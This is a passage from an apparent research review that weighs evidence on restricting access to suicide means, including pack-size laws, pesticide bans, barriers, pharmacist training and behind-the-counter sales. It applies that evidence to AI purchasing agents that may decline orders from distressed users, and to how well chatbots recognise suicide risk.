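The law also covers ordinary purchases of medicines that people keep at home, so over time it could affect the 77% as well. An agent that declines an order because the user has just expressed despair can affect only purchases made for an overdose, and only those made through the agent. If agents handled one in ten of those purchases, refusing every one would affect about 2% of overdoses like these. This estimate extrapolates from hospital patients to people who use purchasing agents, but it suggests that an agent's response to the user's distress, such as encouraging them to ask someone to lock medicines away, could matter for many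 more people than its decision about the order.

### Telling the law's effect from the trend

Three explanations for the fall in deaths in England and Wales imply different patterns of overdoses and survival. If fewer people were becoming suicidal, there should have been fewer overdoses of every size. If hospitals were getting better at treating poisoning, more patients should have survived overdoses of the same size. If the law worked, overdoses should have become smaller, especially those involving tablets from home.

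The English evidence fits the third explanation best, because the number of overdoses stayed roughly level while large ones became less common. It doesn't exclude the second, because treatment also improved during these years. Hawton and colleagues accept that better treatment may explain some of the fall in deaths, but argue that gradual improvements are unlikely to have caused a sudden drop. The law therefore seems more likely to have had a modest benefit than none, but the estimate of 765 lives saved could be much too high or too low.

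Packs changed over several months in 1998, so monthly sales figures could show whether deaths fell as the smaller packs arrived or had already begun to fall. A more suitable comparison would also help, ideally a non-prescription medicine that people keep at home but that the law didn't cover. Aspirin is less suitable because the law covered it, and antidepressants are less suitable because they need a prescription.

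The most informative approach would be to introduce the limits in some regions before others, and to record the size and source of overdoses in every region from well before the first change. If the limits make overdoses smaller, those from home supplies should shrink first in the regions that change first. Britain could not make this comparison because it introduced its limits everywhere at once in 1998, and the English study of where tablets came from took place 24 years later, so it provides no baseline.

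## Do people switch to another method or another seller?

The British pack law saved lives only if the people it kept from dying of a paracetamol overdose did not then die in another way. When a single AI agent declines an order, the buyer may also go to another seller. Researchers have studied both kinds of switching, mostly by looking at what happened after a country changed its gas supply, banned a pesticide or put a barrier on a bridge.

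### Three counts of deaths

To check whether people switched methods, researchers need to know how many people died by the restricted method, by all other methods and in total, before and after the restriction. Suppose 400 people a year die by suicide in a country, 100 of them by a method the government then restricts.

| Deaths per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted method | 100 | 40 | −60 |
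| All other methods | 300 | 320 | +20 |
| Total | 400 | 360 | −40 |

If deaths by a restricted method fall by 60 a year and deaths by other methods rise by 20, 40 fewer people die each year, even if switching caused the whole rise. In that case, of the 60 people who would have died by the restricted method, 20 die by another method, and the rest either make no attempt or survive an attempt by another method. The benefit disappears only if deaths by other methods rise by 60.

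Real figures are harder to interpret because deaths by other methods can rise for reasons unrelated to the restriction, such as a recession. A real benefit can also be hard to detect in total suicides when few people used the restricted method. For example, halving deaths from a method that accounts for 4% of suicides lowers the total by only 2%, which is easy to miss among normal yearly variation.

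### Domestic gas in Britain

British homes once used poisonous gas for cooking and heating. From 1958, suppliers in England and Wales gradually replaced it with a much less toxic kind, and householders didn't have to do anything. According to Wells's *Suicide and Deliberate Self-Harm* (1981), the suicide rate there fell from 121 per million people in 1963 to 80 in 1970. He calculates that 6,700 more people would have died if the rate had stayed at its 1963 level. But the rate was near a post-war peak in 1963 and might have fallen somewhat anyway.

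A general improvement across Europe can't explain the fall. Wells cites a comparison of 18 European countries in which suicide rates rose in 15 between the early 1960s and early 1970s. The fall was smallest among people aged 15 to 24, at about 15%, compared with 25% to 46% in older groups.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that as gas became less toxic, suicides by gas declined in every age group and both sexes. He also reported that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly so in some groups. Even so, later writers often cite his study as evidence that people did not switch. For example, Lin and Lu (2011), in *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan*, describe it as showing no compensating rise in other methods.

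A re-analysis by Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (2000), identified those groups. Among women and younger men, a rise in deaths from drug overdoses offset part of the fall. Among older men, overdose deaths rose only slightly, although doctors prescribed the medicines involved to them more often than to younger men. Having an alternative available was evidently not enough to make people use it. But older men's suicides by every other method also fell, which a safer gas supply would not explain, so it was probably only one of the reasons their suicide rate fell.

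Some of the rise in suicides by other methods may have had causes other than switching. Kreitman and Platt found in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that suicides by methods other than gas closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. If unemployment was driving those deaths up, fewer people switched than the raw figures suggest. However, any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate, and the correlation was lower (0.70) from 1964 to 1974, when the gas was changing fastest.

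Scotland's gas changed too, but the result was much less encouraging. Lim and colleagues report in their 2021 review of restrictions on poisons that Scottish suicides by gas fell from 4.21 to 0.21 per 100,000 people between 1962 and 1975, while the total fell only from 9.10 to 8.16. Suicides by other methods therefore rose by about three-quarters as much as gas suicides fell. Quoting England and Wales as the typical result without mentioning Scotland would be misleading.

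In some countries the total suicide rate even rose. Belgium's rose by 34% after its gas became safer, but switching can explain very little of that. Gas suicides there fell by about 0.6 per 100,000 while suicides by other methods rose by about 5.9, so even if everyone who would have used gas had switched, that would explain only a tenth of the rise in other methods. Unrelated trends can outweigh the effect of a restriction, and they can also make a restriction look more effective than it was. Where suicides by other methods were already declining, some people may have switched without anyone noticing.

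### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka and Taiwan

Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world in 1995, and pesticides were involved in many of the deaths. The government banned the most hazardous class of pesticides in stages between 1984 and 1995, and three more products by 2011. In *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2014) used police records to show that deaths from self-poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 people a year in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. Deaths by one other method rose from 3 per 100,000 in 1975–77 to 8 in 2010–12.

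The rise of 5 is only about a sixth of the fall of 31, and if anything this exaggerates the offset, because the second comparison starts almost twenty years earlier than the first. Deaths by the remaining methods stayed roughly constant and then declined slightly. As in Britain, young people benefited less than the overall figures suggest. The rise in the other method was steepest among those aged 17 to 25, whose rate of suicide by that method roughly doubled between 1989–91 and 2010–12.

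The bans don't explain the whole decline, because suicide among 17- to 25-year-olds began to fall in the early 1980s, before most of the bans took effect. But an earlier analysis by some of the same researchers found that trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war did not match the decline.

Hospital records suggest that the later restrictions worked by making poisoning less deadly, not less common. Between 2004 and 2010, admissions for poisoning rose by 41% among men and 56% among women, but the share of pesticide patients who died in hospital roughly halved. The British pack law also seems to have made overdoses less harmful without making them much rarer. A ban can do this because it changes what people have around them, whereas an agent that declines an order leaves the product as dangerous as before.

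Lin and Lu tested whether people in Taiwan switched to other methods of suicide between 1983 and 1993, after the government had begun restricting pesticides. Poisoning suicides fell from 12.6 to 3.7 per 100,000 among men and from 10.0 to 2.6 among women. Deaths by other methods should have risen if people had been switching, but deaths by the other main method fell in both sexes, and the small rise in the remaining methods was not statistically significant.

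The exception was men aged 25 to 44. Their deaths by other methods rose by about 1.2 per 100,000 while their poisoning deaths fell by 7.4, so most of the reduction in deaths remained even in this group. Lin and Lu also list six earlier studies from Western countries in which some people appeared to switch, in every case a particular group, usually males or the young.

Part of the fall in Taiwan may be due to fewer people working on farms rather than to the restrictions. The choice of years also matters. Lin and Lu stopped at 1993 because the pattern of methods was simpler until then, but suicides by nearly every method rose between 1991 and 2005, and by 2010 the overall rate was higher than in 1987. They suggest that few people switched in the 1980s because other methods were not yet widely known or used. If so, substitution depends partly on which methods people have heard about, and it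 could increase years after a restriction, even if there seemed to be none at first.

### What the ratios in the 2021 review mean

Lim and colleagues brought together 62 studies from 26 countries. Steeg and colleagues rated Lim's review more highly than most others in the umbrella review. For each restriction, Lim's team calculated a rate ratio, the suicide rate after the change divided by the rate before it. A ratio of 1 means no change, 0.5 means the rate halved, and 1.2 means it rose by a fifth. For medicines and pesticides, they compared the year before the restriction with the fifth year after it.

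For the British pack law, the ratio for paracetamol was 0.60, the 40% fall already mentioned. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.46 to 0.77, or a fall of between 23% and 54%. For all other methods the ratio was 0.98, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.02, or anything from a fall of 6% to a rise of 2%.

The best estimate is a slight fall in suicides by other methods, but the interval doesn't rule out even complete substitution, because paracetamol accounted for a small share of suicides. The review gives a total of 4,830 suicides in 1997, of which 149 were by paracetamol and 4,681 by other methods. A 40% fall in paracetamol deaths is about 60 deaths, while a 2% rise in deaths by other methods, which the interval allows, is about 94. The interval rules out only a large rise in other methods. Neither ratio is adjusted for trends that were under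 way before the law.

Looking at many restrictions together should help, since unrelated trends will push some results up and others down. Across 29 restrictions, suicides by the restricted poison fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000, and suicides by other methods fell by a median of 0.09. If everyone had switched methods, suicides by other methods should have risen by about as much as suicides by the restricted poison fell.

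Lim and colleagues also plotted the two changes against each other and fitted a straight line. They reasoned that a slope of −1 would mean complete substitution, and found a slope of −0.06 (interval −0.25 to 0.14). This is weaker evidence against substitution than it appears. The line treats the change in other methods as the explanatory variable, so its slope does not measure the share of the benefit that switching cancelled. Suicides by other methods also varied a great deal for unrelated reasons, and such variation in the explanatory variable pulls the slope towards zero even if people do switch.

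They conclude that nothing suggests the changes in other methods were more than coincidence. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that complete substitution is uncommon. Partial substitution is still likely in some groups, particularly young people, and its extent probably depends on which other methods people know about and find acceptable.

### Barriers and other places

The best evidence on displacement comes from places where people have often gone to end their lives. When a council puts up a barrier at one of them, the same method usually remains available elsewhere, much as goods that one shop won't sell are still sold in another.

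An earlier meta-analysis, which pooled the results of other studies, found that suicides fell by 86% at protected sites and rose by 44% at other sites, a net fall of 28%. For example, if 55 people died at protected sites and 45 elsewhere before the barriers were built, about 8 and 65 would die afterwards. The 20 additional deaths elsewhere would offset part of the reduction of 47 at the protected sites.

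Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, repeated the exercise with more studies and sorted the other sites by distance and type. These are their results where a barrier or similar restriction was the only measure:

| Deaths counted | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the protected sites | 0.09 | 0.04–0.21 |
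| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72–1.38 |
| At other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76–1.29 |
| At sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90–1.58 |
| By the same method anywhere in the study area | 0.77 | 0.65–0.92 |
| By any method | 0.97 | 0.83–1.14 |

The same research group wrote both reviews and has a good explanation for the different results. The earlier review had only six studies of other sites, and a single study from Toronto was largely responsible for the 44% rise. When the Toronto researchers added more years of data, they no longer found an increase at other sites. The newer review also could not adjust for population growth, which would tend to make the barrier appear to have increased deaths at other sites.

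The figures from Too and colleagues don't quite justify their statement that the displacement argument is "likely to be false". The interval for sites of a different or unspecified type extends to 1.58, so it includes the 44% rise from the earlier review, and only six of the studies had data on nearby sites. More importantly, both reviews found that deaths by the same method fell overall, by 28% in the first and 23% in the second, so most people apparently did not go elsewhere.

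The last row of the table is less informative. Too and colleagues note that the method in question may account for only about 5% of suicides. A 23% fall in 5% of deaths would lower the total by just over 1%, which would be too small to detect in their data, where the interval for the total runs from a 17% fall to a 14% rise.

People may not go elsewhere, because the place itself matters to them. An Australian study cited by Too and colleagues found that more than 70% of people who died at such sites lived over 5 km away. Some had probably chosen a site for its reputation or personal meaning, and might not have thought of a less familiar one nearby. Few people would feel that way about an online seller, so switching between sellers could well be more common than switching between bridges.

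A barrier with easy alternatives on either side is a closer parallel. *A Spatial Analysis of Suicide Displacement at a High-Risk Cliff-Based Location* (Torok, Passioura and colleagues, 2023) covers a stretch of Australian coast where a council fenced the main access point and installed cameras, signs and crisis phones. The coastline to the north and south remained open, and a footpath connected it to the fenced area. Deaths in the protected area averaged 8.3 a year before the work and 6.5 after it. Along the rest of the coast, they averaged 8.3 a year before and 8.6 after. Neither trend changed by a statistically significant amount.

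This result suggests that a partial restriction may achieve much less than the 91% reduction in the table. It is not evidence of displacement because, as Torok and colleagues point out, a shift is hard to detect unless deaths at the protected site have clearly fallen. The study was also small and may have missed a real benefit, and the council's measures included help as well as a fence.

### What happens to people who survive an attempt

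The case for delaying a purchase also depends on people often going on living once they get through a crisis. The main evidence comes from studies that follow people after an attempt. *Attempters’ Longterm Survival*, a web page by the Harvard-based campaign Means Matter, is the best-known summary and says that nine out of ten people who survive an attempt will not later die by suicide.

That figure is about right, but it doesn't mean that nine out of ten never try again. In the 2002 review that Means Matter cites, about 7% later died by suicide and another 23% made a further nonfatal attempt. More recently, *Risk of suicide attempt repetition after an index attempt* (De la Torre Luque, Pernau and colleagues, 2023) pooled 110 studies of almost 249,000 people and found that about one in five attempted suicide again. The proportion was higher in studies that followed people for longer.

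Results also depend on who is in the study. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) included everyone who had gone to hospital after harming themselves, whether or not they had meant to die. *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) included only people who had attempted suicide, and found higher death rates.

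| Outcome | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fatal self-harm again (Carroll and colleagues) | 16.3% | 22.4% | Not estimated |
| Death by suicide after self-harm (Carroll and colleagues) | 1.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Death by suicide after an attempt (Demesmaeker and colleagues) | 2.8% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

The risk does not end after ten years. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed 98 people in Finland for 37 years, and 13 of them died by suicide. The group was small and from the 1960s, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but "nine out of ten" may be slightly too high over a whole lifetime.

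Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* tested the belief that a barrier on a bridge would only send people elsewhere. It traced 515 people who had attempted suicide at one bridge and found that about 90% did not later die by suicide or violence, although their suicide rate was still higher than the general population's.

These studies give solid support to the premise that many suicidal crises pass, but less to delaying a purchase by one night. In *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide*, about half of the young people who harmed themselves again within a year of a first hospital visit did so in the first month. A person may feel better in the morning and be in danger again the following week, when a one-night hold would no longer help.

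The people in these studies also differ from someone whose order an agent has declined. They had survived an attempt, so the studies leave out people who died at their first, who may have been more determined. Most had also been to hospital, where staff could treat them and arrange further care. A user whose order is declined gets no comparable care unless the refusal leads them to someone who can help.

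In a Sri Lankan cohort study, *Risk of suicide and repeat self-harm after hospital attendance for non-fatal self-harm*, about 63% of people who had poisoned themselves and later harmed themselves again used the same kind of poison the second time. This suggests a preference, but more than a third switched even though nobody had deliberately taken the first option away.

### How far the comparison with one agent holds

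Almost all the encouraging evidence comes from changes that applied to everyone in a country or everyone who visited a particular place. When Britain changed its gas, households couldn't get the old kind from another supplier. If one agent declines an order, though, the user can still buy from any other seller and may already have a shop's website open in another tab.

In the invented country from earlier, a national restriction prevented 60 deaths by one method, but 20 of those people died by another, so it saved 40. Suppose that one agent had instead declined to sell the product to those 60 people, and that 80% of them had bought it elsewhere the same evening. The refusal would have kept the product from 12 people. If a third of them then died by another method, the refusal would have saved eight.

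The 80% is a guess, and we can't get the real figure from the studies of gas, pesticides and barriers. If it were right, e, the chance that a refusal works, would be 20% in the earlier calculation. The barrier studies suggest that e is above zero, because many people who met an obstacle did not take an alternative that others would think obvious. But buying from another shop takes only a few clicks, which is much easier than travelling to another bridge.

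The comparison would be closer if developers agreed on a common rule, and closer still if retailers applied a product limit to every order, because that limit would also cover customers who shop without an agent.

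## What happens when a buyer has to ask a person

Someone who buys medicine online may not deal with anyone, but a pharmacy has staff at the counter who can ask questions. This makes pharmacists the closest human equivalent of a purchasing agent that may query an order. Researchers have studied the effects of training staff to ask customers about suicide and of requiring customers to ask staff for a product.

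### What pharmacists do about a worrying sale

A pharmacist who is uneasy about a sale can sell less, look for warning signs, ask the customer about suicide, refer them to help, or decline to sell. The pharmacist can enforce a pack-size limit just by counting, but declining because of how a customer seems means judging someone they may never have met before.

In Japan, a pharmacist selling a medicine that the health minister lists as open to abuse must check the buyer's details and decide what quantity proper use requires. *Over-the-Counter Drug Misuse and Dependence* criticises the rule for leaving the quantity to each pharmacist. If a developer only told an agent to use its judgement about quantities, the same problem would arise, since two users with the same order might get different answers.

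Pharmacy staff often meet people at risk but seldom ask them about suicide. In *Experience and attitudes of pharmacy teams towards suicide prevention*, a survey of 403 staff, 71% had dealt with at least one patient about suicide, but only 6% had asked a patient directly. *Pharmacists' Experiences, Perceptions, and Attitudes towards Suicide and Suicide Prevention* (Kamal and Jacob, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found a similar pattern. In one survey of Australian and Canadian pharmacists, 66% said patients had told them outright about suicidal thoughts, while fewer than 15% had raised the subject themselves.

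Sometimes a customer's request is itself a warning sign of suicide risk. *Community pharmacy staff interactions with patients who have risk factors* surveyed 501 staff in North Carolina. Lavigne, Stover and colleagues (2024) report in *A randomized controlled trial protocol for a virtual, scalable suicide prevention gatekeeper* that 22% of those staff had been asked by a customer for a lethal amount of medicine, and 12% had dealt with a patient who expressed suicidal thoughts. Only 7% had any training in suicide prevention, and 90% wanted some.

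### Training staff to ask

Pharm-SAVES is a 30-minute online course that trains American pharmacy staff as gatekeepers. Stover, Lavigne and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Pharm‐SAVES educational module for gatekeeper suicide prevention training*, describe how pharmacy workers and military veterans helped to design it. It teaches five steps:

1. Recognise the warning signs.
2. Ask the person whether they are considering suicide.
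3. Validate their feelings, so that they keep talking.
4. Refer them quickly, usually by calling a crisis line with them.
5. Set a reminder to follow up the next day.

Asking about suicide seems to be the hardest step. The pharmacy workers on the design panel wanted the training videos to show how awkward it is, and in *Impact of a Brief Suicide Prevention Training with an Interactive Video Case*, pharmacy students felt least confident about this step after the course.

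Lavigne's paper describes a randomised trial of the Pharm-SAVES course in four states. The researchers paired similar pharmacies. Staff at both took the course, and staff at one, chosen at random, also worked through two interactive video cases. The main outcome was whether staff who read about an imaginary patient wrote that they would ask about suicide. The trial can show whether the video cases add anything, but it can't show what the course itself achieves because it had no untrained group. The trial's registration, *PHARM-S.A.V.E.S* (University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill), lists 119 participants and a finish date of June 2023. Carpenter, Stover and Shackley (2026) appear to report the results in *The impact of an online suicide prevention training program on community pharmacy*, including improvements in knowledge and confidence.

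A much smaller study came closer to measuring behaviour. Marley, Lavigne and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing three methods to assess learning outcomes for a suicide prevention training*, gave 12 people who had taken the course a written case, then a month later a recorded actor and a live one. Eight of the 12 asked the live actor about suicide, and the other four didn't, even though they knew they were in a study of suicide prevention. Ten referred the actor to the 988 crisis line, so at least two made the referral without asking. With so few people, the true share who would ask could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 90%.

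The Australian evidence comes mainly from *Evaluation of an online advanced suicide prevention training for pharmacists* (Pilbrow, Staniland and colleagues, 2023). Psychologists taught 150 Tasmanian pharmacists in a two-and-a-half-hour workshop over Zoom. The study had no comparison group, and only 12 people answered all three surveys, given before the workshop, just after it and six months later. Among the 45 people whose answers the researchers could compare from before and just after the workshop, self-rated confidence rose from 4.3 to 7.3 out of 10.

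The pharmacists also rated possible replies to a patient before and after the workshop. Afterward they gave good replies higher marks, but they were no better at rejecting bad ones. Six months later, pharmacists were less inclined to think suicide prevention was feasible in their job than they had been just after the workshop. *Does video e-learning improve pharmacy teams' attitudes and preparedness towards suicide prevention?* (2023) and *Suicide prevention training for pharmacy students in Ireland* (O'Driscoll, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) also rely on what people said about themselves before and after training.

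An English trial recorded what staff did with real customers. Solomon, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Lifeguard Pharmacy*, randomly assigned eight pharmacies in Lincolnshire to offer private consultations about suicidal thoughts or domestic abuse, and four to carry on as usual. In six months, the 37 trained staff handled 24 cases, 15 of which involved suicidal thoughts, or about two per pharmacy. One large pharmacy handled 11 of the 24 cases, and three pharmacies had none.

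Staff started 22 of the 24 conversations. Customers could ask for help discreetly by handing over a card, but only one did. Staff blamed the discreet advertising, but the result also suggests that a help button in a shopping app might get little use unless the agent brought up the subject.

The trial can't show how much difference the service made. Two pharmacies moved to the comparison group because they were short of staff, and two from that group asked to offer the service, so the groups were no longer randomly assigned. The comparison pharmacies reported two cases, both found by someone who had taken the training and then moved from another pharmacy. Solomon and colleagues obtained full data on only four customers, partly because staff found it awkward to produce a consent form during a distressing conversation.

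None of these studies measured whether training prevented suicides, or what customers did after a pharmacist declined a sale. In *Pharmacist gatekeeper interventions for suicide prevention*, Zhou and Mohamed (2025) found eight relevant studies, none of which measured an effect on suicides. Pharm-SAVES can't have contributed to the fall in American suicides involving drugs in 2018 and 2019, although Zhou and Mohamed suggest it may have. The students mentioned above took the course in September 2021, and Stover and colleagues were still describing it as newly designed in 2022, when the trial began.

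Behaviour can at least be measured. Ung (2025) proposes that mystery shoppers visit pharmacists repeatedly and give them feedback straight after each conversation. A developer could test an agent similarly with simulated users, and run far more tests than any pharmacy could.

### Barriers that software has and doesn't have

Pharmacists' reasons for not asking are fairly consistent. In a survey covered by Kamal and Jacob, 65% mentioned lack of training, 63% not knowing what to do and 43% lack of confidence. About 60% had felt uncomfortable dealing with someone at risk. Pharmacists in Pilbrow's study also mentioned heavy workloads, too few staff and nowhere private to talk.

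| Barrier in a pharmacy | Would a purchasing agent have it? |
|---|---|
| Little time | No. It can continue a conversation for an hour without keeping other customers waiting. |
| No private space | Partly. Nobody is queuing behind the user, but relatives may share the account and company staff may review the conversation. |
| Low confidence | Not as a feeling. A developer worried about lawsuits may still design an agent that avoids the subject. |
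| Unclear referral routes | Yes. It can give a crisis number, but may not know which local services are open or taking new patients. |

The software's clearest advantage over a person is time. Lifeguard staff thought a consultation needed at least 15 minutes and ideally 20 to 30, which is hard to set aside during a busy shift.

Referral is harder, and in Witry and Carpenter (2023), *Community pharmacist encounters with patients displaying suicide warning signs*, it was one of the two subjects on which pharmacists most wanted training. Pharm-SAVES trains staff to connect the person to a crisis line and not to leave someone with warning signs alone. An agent can display the crisis line's number, but it can't sit with the user until somebody answers.

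Pharmacists also have information that an agent lacks. Lifeguard staff often noticed something was wrong because a regular customer they knew well looked slightly off. A purchasing agent may have a detailed record of a user's words without ever seeing their face. It also has no colleague at the next counter to give a second opinion.

### The Hong Kong shelf study

Shops can put a product behind the counter without training staff or asking them to judge the buyer. Yip, Law and colleagues (2010), in *Restricting the means of suicide*, tested this restriction in Hong Kong with a leisure product that some people had used to end their lives. For a year from July 2006, 40 branches of five retail chains in the district of Tuen Mun locked the product away, so customers had to ask an assistant for it. Shops in the neighbouring district of Yuen Long displayed it as usual. Each district had a little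 over 500,000 residents.

The researchers did not announce the trial. Managers told shop staff that the change was purely administrative, so the staff had no reason to look for signs of distress. Any benefit therefore came from the arrangement itself. The wait averaged about ten minutes. Sales dipped slightly and no customer made a serious complaint, which suggests the burden on ordinary buyers was small.

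| Suicides among residents | Year before | Year of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tuen Mun, by the restricted method | 21 | 10 |
| Tuen Mun, by other methods | 67 | 50 |
| Yuen Long, by the same method | 16 | 23 |
| Yuen Long, by other methods | 51 | 43 |

Deaths by the restricted method roughly halved in Tuen Mun but rose in Yuen Long, and deaths by other methods fell in both districts. Yip and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly suggest" the measure worked and that people did not switch to other methods.

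The numbers are too small for that much confidence. Comparing the two districts gives a relative fall of 67% in Tuen Mun, with a 95% interval from 11% to 88%. But part of that comes from the seven additional deaths in Yuen Long, which may have been chance. In the rest of Hong Kong, including Yuen Long, deaths by the method went from 155 to 149. Measured against that larger and steadier comparison, the fall in Tuen Mun is about 50%, and the interval runs from a 77% fall to a 9% rise. (These are simple calculations from the published counts, and they don't adjust for age or sex.)

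The 17 fewer deaths by other methods in Tuen Mun are also a reason for caution. Locking up one product can't explain them, so either something else was reducing suicides in the district or the year before had been unusually bad. Yip and colleagues acknowledge that one district in each group, with one year of data before and after, is very little evidence, and they call for a larger randomised trial.

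### The same measure in a larger city

New Taipei City in Taiwan, with 3.9 million people, adopted the same measure in May 2012. *Assessing the Efficacy of Restricting Access* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared the city with two others in Taiwan over the first 20 months. Suicides by the restricted method fell by 37% in New Taipei City, or 30% after allowing for existing trends, and the researchers estimated the programme saved 91 lives.

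The comparison cities make this less impressive. The rate in neighbouring Taipei City fell from 3.5 to 2.5 per 100,000, or 29%, with no restriction. Chen and colleagues treat that fall as no change because it was not statistically significant. However, a significant result in one city and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the two cities really differed.

A longer study found no benefit. *Assessing the effect of restricting access* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) followed the same three cities from 2007 to 2017 and found that New Taipei City's rate neither dropped suddenly nor began to fall faster compared with the others. Three of the researchers, including Yip, had also worked on the 2015 study, so the finding didn't come from a rival group. The interval around the sudden change is wide enough to include a modest benefit, but the early estimate of 91 lives saved now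 looks much too optimistic.

### Whether shops keep to the rules

Poor compliance may be one reason for the disappointing result in New Taipei City. Chen and colleagues report that many independent shops and small businesses did not comply, and that the city had the money and staff to audit only the chain supermarkets regularly. No law required any shop to comply. In Hong Kong, by contrast, the researchers visited every participating shop twice during the year to check that it was following the rules.

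Limits on medicine sales have had similar trouble, as the Dublin test purchases showed, but software could enforce them more consistently. A developer can write a cap into ordinary code that checks every basket, so enforcement doesn't depend on staff remembering the rule when the shop is busy or on new staff being trained. If the cap is only an instruction to a language model, compliance has to be tested, as it does in a shop.

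### Asking and having to ask

The evidence for having a person ask about suicide is reasonable but indirect. Training makes staff feel more able to ask, and in small studies many of them do ask. It's plausible that some of the people they refer get help they would otherwise have missed, but nobody has shown that fewer of them die.

Researchers have counted deaths to test whether having to ask for a product prevents suicides, and the results conflict. The Hong Kong study offers some support for friction that applies to every buyer, but the long Taiwanese follow-up weakens that support considerably. A developer who cites the Hong Kong study would also have to mention the Taiwanese one.

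It is also unclear whether any effect would have come from the ten-minute wait, which might have given an impulse time to pass, or from the prospect of speaking to an assistant, which might have put people off. An agent could easily reproduce the wait, but it would reproduce the conversation less well, because users already ask an agent for everything they buy, and typing a request to software is probably less uncomfortable than asking a stranger.

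Outcome data are missing partly because suicide is rare. At Hong Kong's overall rate of about 13 per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need to follow roughly 2.7 million people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 20% fall in suicides. No pharmacy study has been close to that size. The developer of a popular assistant might have enough users to compare two designs, but it would not normally learn which users had died, and finding out would mean linking private conversations to death records.

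## How well an AI agent can recognise risk

To hold back the right orders, a purchasing agent has to distinguish buyers at risk of suicide from everyone else who orders the same thing. Its evidence may include an explicit statement, such as the user writing that they intend to die by suicide, or a pattern in the conversation, such as hopelessness that deepens over several evenings. Or it may have only the contents of the basket.

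An explicit statement is by far the strongest evidence, although some people who make one are quoting a novel, describing a bad year long ago or worrying about a friend. A pattern takes more interpretation. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from other people among the less obvious signs, but many people who are in no danger feel both.

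People at risk buy the same things as everyone else, so an agent can learn almost nothing about risk from a basket unless it contains something with no household use, such as the chemical in *Scott*. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 in every million orders come from a buyer at risk, and that these buyers are ten times as likely as others to order a particular medicine. Only about one in 1,000 orders for that medicine would then come from a buyer at risk. The real difference is probably less than tenfold for a product found in nearly every home, especially as most patients in the English hospital study had taken tablets already in the house.

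### How well clinicians predict suicide

Clinicians can't predict with any certainty who will die by suicide, even though they can ask questions, read medical records and watch a patient's face. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, clinicians combine what a patient says with the patient's circumstances and history, often using a structured set of questions such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The strongest predictor is past self-harm or a past attempt, and most AI systems have no information about either.

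Even that predictor is weak in absolute terms. Only 1.6% of the self-harm patients in Carroll and colleagues' study died by suicide within a year, so labelling them all "high risk" would be wrong about the coming year for more than 98% of them. The primer quotes a similar estimate from Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

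Risk labels also go out of date. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a person can move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation. Someone labelled "low risk" may soon act on suicidal thoughts they never mentioned, and a "high risk" label may stay with someone who has recovered and may suffer from being treated as a danger to themselves. The primer reports that mental-health professionals debate how far, if at all, they should assign risk levels.

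A purchasing agent only has to judge whether the current order is connected with suicidal intent, which is a narrower task than forecasting suicide risk over the next two years. It can also ask the user. But its developer would rarely find out whether it had judged an order correctly.

There is also no agreed standard for measuring the software. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 151 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a person who might be at risk. When two clinicians rated the severity of the same suicide risk, they chose the same level 65.7% of the time, less often than for self-harm, substance misuse or domestic violence. They agreed 81.7% of the time on questions about identifying a suicide risk that was present. A developer can reasonably expect software to detect that something is wrong, but an agent whose rules depend on telling "moderate"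 from "high" risk would be relying on a distinction that clinicians often draw differently.

### What chatbots notice and whether they follow it up

By February 2026, most of the large AI companies had some automatic check for suicide and self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz describe one at Anthropic that used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to trigger a banner with crisis resources. Google's Gemini redirected the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. Meta supplied outside developers with an optional classifier.

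OpenAI has published the most about results. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, after work with more than 170 mental-health experts, responses that fell short of the company's standard became 65% to 80% less common. Citing the same post, heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that in a test of 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 responded as specified 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI developed both the model and the standard, and a reply can meet that standard without showing whether the same model should go on to place an order.

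The K-Bench results are broader and more recent. Vowels and colleagues tested 125 set-ups of 33 models from 14 providers in the same 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns each. In 160 of them, the simulated person was at risk in some way. On a scale of 0 to 100, the set-ups averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the risk (finding out what is going on and how serious it is). Exploration scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1, so the choice of model matters greatly.

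These scores may be somewhat too high. GPT-4o played every patient, and the researchers could check its realism only against real conversations with people who were not at risk. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although it matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items.

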